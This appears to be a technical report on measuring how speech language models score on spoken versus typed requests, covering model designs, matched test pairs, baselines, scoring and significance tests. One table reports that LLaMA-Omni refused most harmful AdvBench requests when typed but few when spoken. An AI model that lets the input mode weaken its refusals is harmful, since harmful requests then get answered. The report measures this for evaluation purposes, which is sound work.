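# The gap between spoken and typed requests in language models: reasoning, instruction following and refusals

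## What the gap is and how models take in speech

When someone speaks a request instead of typing it, a language model that accepts both speech and text may answer less accurately, ignore part of an instruction or decide differently whether to refuse. The speech-text gap is the model's score with typed input minus its score with spoken input on the same items. The comparison makes sense for requests whose words carry the whole meaning, because the voice then gives no reason for a different reply.

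One such request comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Jamey is known to be truthful, but Raymond calls Jamey a liar. Audrie then accuses Raymond of lying, Michaela accuses Audrie, and Rashida accuses Michaela. The question is whether Rashida is truthful. She does, because Raymond must be lying, so Audrie is truthful and Michaela lies. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave the puzzle to Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model from Alibaba that accepts both text and speech. It answered "Yes" to the text, "No" to the recording, and "Yes" to the same recording at 1.2 times the speed. In a second evaluation, with different instructions and a shorter limit on the reply, it answered both the text and the recording correctly, so a single item can illustrate the gap but cannot establish one.

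In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) formalizes the reason for expecting agreement. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer. If I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0, the audio holds almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the transcript. Billa predicts that on such tasks a model given speech and the same text model given a transcript will agree item by item, including on mistakes. This prediction goes further than the formula, which limits what the audio could add but does not ensure that a network uses the words equally well in speech and in text.

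Typed input is not a fair baseline when the way something is said matters. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with typed input on MMSU, a benchmark in which stress, intonation or pauses can decide the answer. This was partly because their scoring program could not extract an answer from 257 of the 2,420 typed replies.

### Routes from sound to answer

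In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript, a text model answers the transcript, and a synthesiser speaks the answer if the user wants to hear it. The text model splits the transcript into tokens, or word pieces, just as it would typed text. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of voice assistants, includes a cascade built from OpenAI's recogniser Whisper-large-v3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Any difference between typed and spoken results in such a system must come from the transcript, such as a wrong word, lost punctuation or a number spelled out.

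Speech-native models don't use that transcript. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, trained several that share a design. A speech encoder, again Whisper-large-v3, converts the sound into a series of vectors. An adapter of two small network layers then shortens the series by a factor of five and gives each vector the size that the text model expects. A text model normally looks up each token in a table and processes the resulting vector, called an embedding, so the adapted speech vectors can go in the same sequence as the embeddings of any typed text. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a similar design, with an encoder initialized from Whisper, a pooling step that halves the number of vectors, and a two-layer adapter. In both designs, the text model receives one vector per slice of time, without any match to vocabulary entries or any marker of where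 words end.

How much text the vectors already contain when they enter the text model varies between models. Billa trained simple classifiers to spell out the spoken characters from these vectors. They recovered about half the characters in Qwen2-Audio but 3% in Ultravox, another open model, whose text model has to do most of the transcribing itself. When Billa read Ultravox's last layer through the model's own vocabulary, 34% of the tokens occurred in the true transcript. Removing the directions that predict text reduced both models' scores to nearly zero on every task. Removing equally many random directions lowered Ultravox's score by 4 points on sorting news stories by topic but by about 12 on commonsense questions, so the damage was not wholly specific to text. Still, Billa has good grounds for calling these models cascades in disguise, at least for tasks that can be done from the words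 alone.

A speech-to-speech model adds a part that produces sound. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which one component, Thinker, writes the reply as text and another, Talker, turns it into audio codes. Thinker is a text model with encoders attached, and it receives the same kind of time-slice vectors as in the layout above. Talker receives both Thinker's internal vectors and the text tokens. It needs the tokens to identify which word to pronounce, because words that sound nothing alike can have very similar internal vectors. According to *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026), the later Qwen3-Omni keeps this design, and its Talker produces a frame of codes every 80 milliseconds. Because the reply exists as text as well as sound, a tester can score the text without pronunciation affecting the result.

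Full-duplex models don't need a question to end before the answer begins. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, is the standard open example. Its core takes in new input every 80 milliseconds. *RetroThinker* (2026) lists the inputs as codes for the user's audio, the latest piece of the model's own text, and codes for the model's own audio. The core uses these to predict the next piece of text, and a smaller network then predicts the next sound. The core began as a text model, but it never receives a finished question as one block, and *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue systems, notes that Moshi has no explicit turns. Moshi also didn't accept typed instructions when Chen and colleagues tested it, so they had no typed score from which to calculate a gap. Full-duplex systems can also be built without a speech-native core. DuplexCascade, listed in the references of *Causal Analysis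 and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026), gets the same behaviour from a recogniser, a text model and a synthesiser working in very short turns.

With delegation, a voice model passes a hard request to a separate text model and speaks the result. The text model receives text written by the voice model, which may be a transcript or a loose summary of the request. A voice model that can call tools can delegate in this way. *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that GPT-Live, the full-duplex model behind ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause or call a tool. ChatGPT Voice had earlier used a cascade of three models, and then a single model that waited for silence, so a gap measured on it reflects the design in use at the time.

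### Why speech is the longer input

At 170 words a minute, a 40-second spoken question contains about 113 words (170 × 40/60). *FLM-Audio* (2025) puts one second of speech at three to four text tokens, so the same question typed out takes up roughly 120 to 160 positions in the text model's input.

The length of the spoken version depends on the encoder's frame rate, the number of vectors it delivers per second. Qwen2.5-Omni first computes a spectrogram, a record of the strength of each frequency band, with a new column every 10 milliseconds, or 4,000 columns for the 40-second question. The encoder condenses these to one frame per 40 milliseconds, or 25 per second, so the question takes up 1,000 positions, six to eight times the typed length. Newer encoders produce fewer frames. *OmniCodec* (2026) reports 12.5 frames per second for Qwen3-Omni's encoder, and Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical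 Report* (2026) reports 6.25 for its successor.

| Input | Time per position | Positions per second | Positions for the 40-second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | – | – | about 120–160 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 40 ms | 25 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 80 ms | 12.5 | 500 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 160 ms | 6.25 | 250 |

Speaking pace also affects how many positions a spoken request fills. In the VoiceBench set with the longest questions, a question averages 53 words and 23.6 seconds, or about 135 words a minute. At that pace, the same 113 words last 50 seconds and fill about 1,250 positions in Qwen2.5-Omni, while the typed version fills the same number as before.

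Some researchers suspect that the gap arises because speech inputs are longer than text and each part carries less meaning, a view cited in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026). Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, suspect nearly the opposite, that pooling, which shortens the input, blurs the boundaries between words until the model can't track who said what. They infer this from which tasks fail and did not test it by varying the frame rate. If they are right, the shorter inputs of recent encoders make such errors more likely.

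### Word errors and wrong answers

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, the number of words substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I), divided by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "Ka says Yolanda tells the truth" and the transcript reads "Cass says Yolanda tells truth", the transcript gets one of the six words wrong and drops another, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

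The measure gives every word the same weight, but some words matter more to the answer than others. In one of Billa's examples, the recording mentions a mountie at a subway. Ultravox and the cascade built on the same text model both turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the only clue pointing to Canada, and both chose New York City over Toronto. Names in a truth-telling puzzle, by contrast, are little more than labels. In the entity-binding study, Hsu and colleagues replaced every name in the typed puzzles with a random string, and Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, while the gap between typed and spoken versions was 34 points. On one spoken puzzle, the model answered wrongly by default but correctly when told to list the people before reasoning, even though it wrote "Cass" for Ka and "Ignatia" for Inga.

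A model can also answer a spoken question differently from the typed version even when the speech is transcribed correctly. In their layer-wise study of 1,000 BIG-Bench Hard items, Hsu and colleagues found 178 that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly from text but wrongly from speech. They class the transcripts of 123 of these as correct. A recogniser's transcript doesn't show how the speech-native model processed the words, but a correct one shows that they were audible, which rules out a bad recording as the explanation for most of these failures.

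Some mistakes on spoken questions are not caused by speech. On the news-sorting task, when Ultravox and its matching cascade were both wrong, they picked the same wrong category 96% of the time, and 81% of those joint errors followed a correct transcription. The text model they share would presumably make the same errors on typed input, which would lower the spoken and typed scores without changing the gap between them.

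### What can change, and how to score it

Speaking a request instead of typing it can change a model's accuracy, instruction compliance and refusals. Accuracy is whether the answer is right. Instruction compliance is whether the reply meets stated requirements, such as a format or word count. Refusal is whether the model declines, which is correct for a harmful request but an error, called over-refusal, for a harmless one. Chen and colleagues tested all of these except over-refusal, and their results for three 2024 systems show that the behaviours are only loosely related. Each cell gives the typed score, then the spoken score, in percent.

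| System | Right answers (OpenBookQA) | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 67.9 → 49.5 | 28.7 → 20.7 | 96.7 → 96.7 |
| DiVA | 76.7 → 25.5 | 68.7 → 34.9 | 99.2 → 98.3 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 79.3 → 27.5 | 45.4 → 10.2 | 98.5 → 11.4 |

With spoken input, DiVA's accuracy on four-option questions fell to the level of guessing, but it still refused almost every harmful request. LLaMA-Omni's accuracy dropped about as much, and it stopped refusing harmful requests. Both models are old, but in later models too, a small gap in accuracy is no evidence that the gap in refusals is also small.

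In all three cases, the gap is the text score minus the speech score, in percentage points, so a positive gap means the model does worse on speech. Xiang and colleagues use the same sign. For refusals, this requires a score where higher is better, either the share of harmful requests refused or the share of harmless ones answered. The gap can be negative, as in VoiceBench, where the Whisper and Llama cascade scored 72.5% on typed OpenBookQA questions and 81.5% on spoken ones, a gap of −9.0. A transcript cannot contain more information than the question it came from, so such a result probably comes from the wording or the answer format rather than any benefit of speech.

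The gap is also a net figure. In matched pairs, where the same request is typed in one version and spoken word for word in the other, an item whose outcome differs between the two is a flip. The gap is the number of flips against speech minus the number in its favour, divided by the number of items. In the run with the 178 failures, another 56 items came out right only from speech, so the gap was (178 − 56)/1,000, or 12.2 points, from 234 flips. The second evaluation, which used different instructions, had 233 flips against speech and 107 in its favour, so its gap was nearly the same, at 12.6 points, but came from 340 flips.

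Papers often call the score difference the "modality gap", but that term has an older meaning. Liang and colleagues used it in 2022 for the distance between image and text vectors, which occupy separate regions of a shared space inside models that handle both. Speech researchers have adopted both senses, and *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) extends the term to the quality of the language in generated speech. This report uses "speech-text gap" only for the difference in scores. The internal distance may help explain that difference but can't be used to measure it. Similarity between speech and text vectors accounted for 75% of the variation in the score gap across checkpoints that Xiang and colleagues trained by adjusting a small set of added weights, and 39% across those where they retrained the whole model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the two sets of vectors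 become similar in the middle layers, but the model still answers spoken and typed requests differently.

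## Setting up a fair comparison between text and speech

Any difference between the typed and spoken runs, apart from the speech itself, is also counted in the speech-text gap. A number misread in the audio, a tighter length limit on one set of replies or a scoring program that fails on one style of answer can each add several points. A tester has to start by matching the typed and spoken items, because no statistical test can correct for mismatched pairs.

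### Choosing the items

Many text benchmarks consist of exam questions. Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2025), in *Preservation of Language Understanding Capabilities in Speech-Aware Large Language Models*, argue that simply recording such questions and playing them to a model gives inconclusive results, because hardly anyone would read a voice assistant a few worked examples, then a question, then a list of possible answers. The researchers filtered 154,536 samples from Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a popular collection of text benchmarks, removing those that were too long or had too many formulas and symbols. This left 2,470 prompts (1.6%), all from eleven tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

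*Is Text All You Need?* (2026) applies a looser standard to the same source. Its test set adds 3,392 questions from 18 more BIG-Bench Hard categories to VoiceBench's 1,000, accepting questions if someone could read them aloud. The right standard depends on the purpose. A question that nobody would ask can still show whether a model reasons as well from speech as from text, since it is equally odd in both versions. But it is a poor guide to what users will experience, and for that purpose the objection holds even for the 2,470 questions that survived filtering. Rewriting each question the way a person might ask it, as the benchmark VERA does, helps only if the typed version is rewritten in the same way.

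VoiceBench, which Xiang and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both draw on, lies somewhere in between. In the 2026 journal version, Chen and colleagues describe 6,783 items in eight sets, with no recording longer than 30 seconds. Three people removed requests that are hard to say aloud, including mathematics and programming. The benchmark keeps requests whose replies would be awkward to speak, such as formatted documents, because it scores the replies as text.

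| Set | Items | Average words | Voices | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 | 19 | synthetic | quality of open answers |
| CommonEval | 200 | 8 | human | quality of open answers |
| SD-QA | 553 | 7 | human | correct facts |
| OpenBookQA | 455 | 44 | synthetic | choice among four options |
| MMSU | 3,074 | 53 | synthetic | choice among four options |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,000 | 51 | human | choice between two answers |
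| IFEval | 345 | 31 | synthetic | instructions followed |
| AdvBench | 520 | 12 | synthetic | harmful requests refused |

The overall VoiceBench score is the unweighted average of its eight component scores, so 200 CommonEval questions count as much as 3,074 from MMSU. Qwen2-Audio's overall gap of 8.2 points includes a gap of 18.5 points on OpenBookQA and none on refusals, so the overall gap is a poor guide to any one behaviour.

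Two unrelated test sets share the name MMSU. The one in VoiceBench consists of exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, cut down to four options each and read aloud. The other, introduced in *MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), pairs short audio clips with typed questions about them. It has 5,000 questions in 47 tasks, and many depend on how the speaker says something, for example with sarcasm or with stress on one word. The quickest way to tell the two sets apart is by the number of items. The VoiceBench set has 3,074, and the other has 5,000, or 2,420 for the reasoning questions alone.

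Hsu and colleagues found a 34.3-point advantage for speech with Qwen2.5-Omni on those 2,420 reasoning questions. The unreadable typed replies explain at most 10.6 points of it (257/2,420). With MiniCPM-o, another open model, speech was ahead by 26.9 points although only four typed replies were unreadable. Hsu and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to cues in the sound, but some tasks probably have another explanation. When picking the best continuation of a passage, which should depend on its words, both models scored 22.7% with typed input and at least 99% with speech. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the typed prompts probably left out the passage spoken in the clip. If so, the typed and spoken versions weren't equivalent.

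Researchers can catch both problems by giving a strong text model only the exact words of each item and dropping any item it can't answer. Chen and colleagues did something similar for SD-QA, keeping only questions that at least one of three leading text models answered correctly.

The model must also be able to answer the typed questions. On VoiceBench's BIG-Bench Hard questions, Qwen2-Audio scored 56.1% typed and 54.7% spoken. Guessing gives about 50%, so the score had little room to fall, and the 1.4-point gap doesn't show that the model handles speech well. On SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of the exam benchmark MMLU, Hsu and colleagues measured a gap of 43.1 points for the same model.

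### Making matched pairs

Some written text, such as "3/4", "Dr." or "(B)", has no single spoken form. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each item in a speakable form before Google's speech synthesiser read it. They then checked the recordings by hand and revised the text where necessary. A tester who follows this method should also use the rewritten form for the typed version, because otherwise the two versions would differ in wording as well as in mode.

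Answer options need spoken labels because speech has no line breaks to show where one option ends and the next begins. In the 2024 version of VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues joined the question, its options and a closing instruction to choose A, B, C or D into one prompt. If a recording garbles "B", the model may pick the right option and still get the item wrong.

Running a speech recogniser over the recordings is an easy way to look for such faults. Hsu and colleagues used Whisper-large-v2 to transcribe 200 random recordings from each of their two benchmarks. The average word error rate was 3.3% on SpeechMMLU and 4.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, and on both, Whisper recovered at least 98% of the labels and set phrases that mark the question, options and answer. Within BIG-Bench Hard, the error rate was 9.7% on the truth-telling puzzles, against 2.6% to 3.2% in the other three categories. A mismatch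 can be the recogniser's own mistake, particularly with unusual names, so someone has to listen to the flagged recordings.

The gap between text and speech scores depends on the voice, even when the recordings are flawless. Chen and colleagues had five synthetic voices read the same AlpacaEval questions and rated the answers from 1 to 5. LLaMA-Omni scored 4.58 with typed input, 4.03 with Google's female voice and 3.54 with a voice from the open synthesiser MeloTTS. On a 100-point scale, the two voices scored 11.0 and 20.8 points below typed input. Human recordings can widen the gap further. Volunteers recorded the CommonEval questions on their own devices, and the gap for VITA, an open model with a less extensively trained speech encoder, was 34.6 points. It was 13.4 points when a synthesiser read the same questions.

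The ranking of models changed much less. Rankings on human and synthetic CommonEval recordings had a Kendall correlation of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. Synthetic speech is therefore adequate for ranking models, but the size of any gap it measures applies only to the voices tested.

Kubis and colleagues deal with this by cloning many voices. They made 43 recordings of each prompt, 29 in different accents and 14 covering each combination of seven age ranges and two genders. Their robustness score counts an item only if the model gives the same answer to every recording and to the typed prompt. This is strict, because a model with a 95% chance of matching its typed answer on each recording, independently of the others, would match on all 43 only 11% of the time (0.95^43).

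A model can also get a high robustness score by failing consistently. Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, had the highest robustness, 70%, but answered 21% of typed prompts and 8% of spoken ones correctly. Among items that a model answered correctly for at least one speaker, robustness was 0.2% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 1.6% for Ultravox, even though Ultravox answered 58% of the recordings of those items correctly. Reporting the gap separately for each group of voices is a more useful way to measure its size than a score that one odd recording can set to zero.

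### Choosing the text baseline

The typed score can come from the speech model itself, from the text model it was built from, or from the same company's best text model, and this choice determines what the comparison measures.

| Text baseline | What the gap includes |
|---|---|
| The same model with typed input | the loss from receiving the question as speech |
| The text model it was built from | that loss, plus any abilities lost or gained in later training |
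| The maker's best text model | all of that, plus differences in size, training data and reasoning time |

Xiang and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues take the spoken and typed scores from the same model. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* takes the typed score from the original text model instead. Billa cites earlier work that calls this second comparison the "text understanding gap". Papers often report either one as the modality gap, so a reader has to check which model produced the typed score.

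The measured gap can depend heavily on which model's typed score is used as the baseline. LLaMA-Omni was built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also the text model in Chen and colleagues' cascade. Typed input skips the cascade's speech recogniser, so the cascade's typed scores are Llama's own. On BIG-Bench Hard, Llama scored 75.4% typed, and LLaMA-Omni scored 61.3% typed and 49.2% spoken. LLaMA-Omni's spoken score is therefore 12.1 points below its own typed score and 26.2 points below Llama's. The 14.1-point difference between those gaps is due to forgetting, the loss of abilities that the text model had before its speech training.

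The same-model baseline isolates the effect of speech, but it can make a model look too good if its typed answers have also deteriorated. If training lowered a model's text ability to the level of its speech ability, the gap would be zero. Reporting both gaps prevents this misreading and requires only one more typed run.

The cascade's gap of −9.0 points on OpenBookQA, mentioned earlier, needs correcting. It comes from the 2024 version of VoiceBench. The journal version swaps the typed and spoken scores, which makes the gap +9.0 points, so the apparent advantage of speech most likely came from a mix-up between two table cells.

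Sometimes the only available baseline is a text model from the same company. GPT-4o-Audio did not accept typed requests in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the closest typed baseline is GPT-4o, OpenAI's general text model at the time. GPT-4o averaged 89.8 over the eight sets with typed input, and GPT-4o-Audio averaged 86.1 with speech, a difference of 3.6 points. GPT-4o-mini-Audio averaged 82.2, which is 7.6 points below GPT-4o, but some of that difference comes from its smaller size.

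Differences between text models can also distort comparisons that are not about scores. When Billa measured how often speech models and cascades gave the same answers, using a different text model in the cascade lowered their measured agreement by up to 0.13 on kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the broad third baseline is the right one for a customer deciding whether to type or speak to a company's products, because the customer gets all of those differences together.

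### Separating the question from the answer

A voice assistant also speaks its reply, and that can reduce accuracy too. Combining typed and spoken questions with written and spoken answers gives four conditions.

| | Written answer | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question | TT | TS |
| Spoken question | ST | SS |

The difference between ordinary text chat and a full voice conversation is TT − SS, which splits into two parts:

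TT − SS = (TT − ST) + (ST − SS)

The drop in score from text to speech has two parts, one from the spoken question and one from the spoken answer. Suppose a model scores 80 with typed questions and written answers (TT), 72 with spoken questions and written answers (ST), and 60 when both are spoken (SS). It loses 20 points in total, 8 from the spoken question and 12 from the spoken answer. If it scores 70 with typed questions and spoken answers (TS), then speaking the answer lowers the score by 10 points after a typed question and 12 after a spoken one, so the two effects interact slightly.

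*Stream RAG* (2025) measures the effect of output format alone. Three speech-native models answered the same spoken questions in text and in speech, and all three were more accurate in text. When the models also received results from a tool such as search, their text answers generally improved, but their spoken answers remained less accurate than text throughout. Two of the models recovered part of the loss when they wrote out their reply before speaking it. A tester who compared only text input and output (TT) with speech input and output (SS) would have attributed this whole loss to a failure to understand speech.

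VoiceBench and the BIG-Bench Hard results of Hsu and colleagues compare TT (text in, text out) with ST (speech in, text out), so they don't measure how much replying in speech lowers a model's scores. With Qwen2.5-Omni, a tester can score both the text and the audio of the same reply. Testers usually transcribe the audio before scoring it, so the speech recogniser's errors count against the model. People can score a sample of the replies by ear to show how large that effect is.

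Some models don't allow all four conditions. *IHBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how voice agents recover from interruptions, reran fifteen configurations with transcripts in place of audio but left out the OpenAI models and Kimi-Audio-7B, which don't accept text-only input. For such models, a tester can measure ST − SS but not how much performance drops when the question is spoken instead of typed.

### Keeping prompts, budgets and scoring equal

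In their most carefully matched runs, Hsu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same system prompt and the same instruction about how to end its reply for typed and spoken questions. Both conditions allowed reasoning, with a limit of 256 tokens. Both used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so random choices could not make the two versions differ. The same program extracted all the answers and marked replies wrong if it could not read them, which happened with 3 typed and 19 spoken replies. Even if all 19 spoken replies had contained the right answer, the gap would only have fallen from 12.6 points to 10.7.

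The reasoning limit matters more as models reason for longer. If the typed version can write a long chain of thought and the spoken version has to answer immediately, the measured gap includes any benefit from that reasoning. A product may well impose this difference to keep a conversation moving. The tester should then report it as a property of the product and also run both modes with the same limit.

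Studies also differ in whether the instruction is typed or spoken, which is easy to overlook. Hsu and colleagues typed it in both conditions, so only the question changed from text to speech. VoiceBench's multiple-choice recordings include the instruction, so a model can fail by mishearing what form the answer should take. Both methods are defensible, but only the second also tests whether the model can follow spoken instructions.

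The scoring method can reverse the result. In a smaller run on 300 BIG-Bench Hard items, MiniCPM-o scored 50.0% on typed requests and 56.7% on spoken ones, a 6.7-point lead for speech. But the scoring program could not read 98 of the typed replies and 51 of the spoken ones, and these counted as wrong. Among the replies it could read, 150 of 202 typed (74.3%) and 170 of 249 spoken (68.3%) were correct, a 6.0-point lead for text. That is close to the 7.7-point lead that Hsu and colleagues report for the same model in their main benchmark comparison. The apparent advantage of speech seems to come from the format of the replies.

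Leaving out unreadable replies is generally a bad idea, because the typed and spoken scores then cover different items. It is better to revise the instruction and the program until nearly all replies in both conditions are readable, count the remaining failures in the total and report how many there were. *Is Text All You Need?* reports the share of readable replies beside accuracy for this or a similar reason. The rule for marking an answer correct also needs care. Kubis and colleagues accept a reply only if it contains the right answer and none of the other options. A reply that discusses the other options before choosing the right one is therefore marked wrong, which may be one reason their four models got only 13% to 34% of typed prompts right.

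Scores from separate runs should never go into one subtraction. Hsu and colleagues report several runs of Qwen2.5-Omni on BIG-Bench Hard, with different instructions, token limits and scoring:

| Run | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark comparison | 72.7 | 59.9 | 12.8 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 71.9 | 59.7 | 12.2 |
| Shared instructions, 256 tokens | 74.1 | 61.5 | 12.6 |
| Test of repeated words | 62.4 | – | – |
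| Test of adjusted internal vectors | – | 62.3 | – |

The three runs that tested both modes agree to within a point. A reader who compared the typed score in the fourth row with the spoken score in the fifth would find a gap of 0.1 and conclude that Qwen2.5-Omni handles speech as well as text.

### Testing on pairs

Two averages hide which items changed. The run with shared instructions gives the full count for 1,000 matched pairs.

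| | Right from speech | Wrong from speech |
|---|---|---|
| Right from text | 508 | 233 |
| Wrong from text | 107 | 152 |

If speech made no difference, the 340 flips should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With b for the items right only from text and c for those right only from speech:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (233 − 107)² / (233 + 107) = 126² / 340 ≈ 46.7

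A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so 46.7 leaves almost no doubt that there is a gap. Hsu and colleagues use the exact version of the test, which is more reliable than this approximation when there are only a few dozen flips.

The test does not give the size of the gap, for which the tester needs an interval. With n pairs, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(340 − 126²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.018

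or 1.8 points. The 95% interval is 12.6 ± 1.96 × 1.8, roughly 9 to 16 points. Hsu and colleagues compute the intervals for their own comparisons with a bootstrap. They draw 10,000 new samples from the items, always keeping the two outcomes of an item together, and read the interval off the spread of the results. This method also works for scores that are not simply right or wrong.

Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give a margin of 4.1 points instead of 3.5. Pairing helps more when fewer items flip. In the run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which had 234 flips, pairing reduces the margin from 4.1 to 2.9 points, about as much as doubling the number of items would.

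Answers can flip between right and wrong even when the mode stays the same, so flips between text and speech don't by themselves show that speech is the cause. When Hsu and colleagues played the same recordings at 1.2 times the speed, 151 wrong answers became right and 129 right answers became wrong. Those 280 flips are not far short of the 340 between text and speech, though they nearly cancel out, with a McNemar statistic of only 1.7. A tester who wants to interpret the number of flips should therefore also run a second version of the speech, or of the text with trivial changes, and count how many answers flip.

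Showing that a gap is negligible requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. The tester chooses a margin they consider small enough to ignore, then checks whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. *IHBench* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points. For six Gemini configurations together, the gap in completing the agent's task was 0.7 points, and the test established equivalence. For nine open-weight configurations, the gap was 7.9 points, and the test did not establish equivalence even with a margin of 5. The Gemini result pools 2,568 outcomes, so it applies to the group and not necessarily to each configuration.

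Such a claim takes more data than most testers expect. To show equivalence at the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the gap has to fit inside the margin. If 34% of items flip, as in the example from Hsu and colleagues, and the observed gap is exactly zero, a margin of 2 points requires 1.645 × √(0.34/n) ≤ 0.02, or about 2,300 items. With 1,000 items, the interval would extend 3 points on either side of zero.

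Finally, the tester should split the result by category. Hsu and colleagues give this breakdown, with 250 items per category, for the run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, so it corresponds to the 12.2-point gap, not the table of 1,000 pairs above.

| Category | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-telling puzzles | 89.6 | 52.0 | 37.6 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 64.8 | 56.8 | 8.0 |
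| Order of adjectives | 75.2 | 72.0 | 3.2 |
| Following directions | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the gap comes from the truth-telling puzzles, where Hsu and colleagues suspect that the model loses track of who said what. Without them, the mean gap falls to about 3.7 points. This remaining gap is small but probably real. The model got 94 fewer puzzles right in speech than in text, so the puzzles account for at least 94 of the run's 234 flips, leaving at most 140 among the other 750 items. Even with all 140, the 95% interval for the remaining gap would run from about 0.7 to 6.8 points.

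The average gap of 12.2 points also depends on the set having equally many items of each kind. If truth-telling puzzles had made up a tenth of the set instead of a quarter, with the other three categories sharing the rest equally, the same model would have had a gap of about 7 points.

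## Measuring the gap in knowledge and reasoning

The truth-telling puzzles that account for most of Qwen2.5-Omni's gap also make up a quarter of Big Bench Audio, a widely used test of spoken reasoning. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and their providers, introduced the test in *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* in December 2024. It took 250 questions from each of four categories of BIG-Bench Hard and had 23 synthetic voices read them. In the other three categories, a model has to say whether an argument is valid, whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, or how many items of one kind a list contains. None of the four categories requires specialist knowledge. In a sample question from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, someone walks ten steps, turns around, and walks four steps and then six, which brings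 them back to where they began.

Averaged over three runs, GPT-4o scored 92% with typed questions and written answers, 74% with typed questions and spoken answers, and 66% when both were spoken. Whisper transcribed the spoken answers, and another language model marked them, with instructions to overlook misspelt names. Artificial Analysis concluded that the spoken question and the spoken answer both contribute to the loss. If so, the spoken answer accounts for 18 points of it and the spoken question for another 8.

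But "GPT-4o" refers to several models here. The text model of August 2024 scored 92%, while GPT-4o Realtime Preview of October 2024, a separate speech-to-speech variant, scored 66%. The 74% presumably comes from an audio variant too, since the August model needed a synthesiser to speak. Some of the 26-point gap may therefore reflect weaker reasoning in the audio variants, which would also have lowered their scores on typed questions.

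The cascade is a better control. Whisper transcribed the recordings, the August text model answered, and a synthesiser read the answers aloud. This setup scored close to the 92% for pure text, so the recordings were clear enough to reason from, and reading the text model's answers aloud did little to lower the score. The drop to 66% therefore came from inside the realtime model.

### What a near-perfect score can show

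By 16 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had Big Bench Audio results for 44 models. A selection follows, with the time each model took to start speaking.

| System | Score (%) | Seconds to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 99.7 | 8.83 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2 | 1.54 |
| Phonic 1, high effort | 98.9 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high effort | 96.6 | 1.14 |
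| GPT-Realtime-2, medium effort | 93.3 | 1.22 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal effort | 71.8 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high effort | 96.6 | 2.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort | 71.3 | 0.96 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 90.1 | 1.34 |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 83.3 | 0.98 |
| Moshi | 4.4 | – |

The leaderboard doesn't report scores for typed questions, but the top system gets 99.7% from speech, so it could score at most 0.3 points higher from text. Its gap on these 1,000 questions has closed. The leaders have also overcome earlier models' weakness on spoken truth-telling puzzles. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal solved these no better than chance, though Phi-4 solved 91.6% of the typed ones. Such a failure alone would lower a model's Big Bench Audio score by about 10 points. Even if all of Qwen Audio 3.0's errors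 were on these puzzles, it would still have solved about 97% of them.

The missing typed score matters more further down the table. GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal effort might also score 71.8% on typed questions, which would mean no gap, or it might score nearly 100%, which would mean a gap of about 28 points. GPT-Live-1 can delegate reasoning to a text model, here GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*. Without Astra's typed score, we can't tell whether GPT-Live-1 lost its 10 points because the text model made mistakes, because the voice model relayed questions badly, or because the voice model answered some questions without delegating them.

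Reducing reasoning effort from high to minimal lowers GPT-Realtime-2's score on spoken questions by 24.8 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's by 25.3, nearly as much as the 26-point gap between text and speech in 2024. Unequal reasoning limits alone could therefore produce a gap of about that size.

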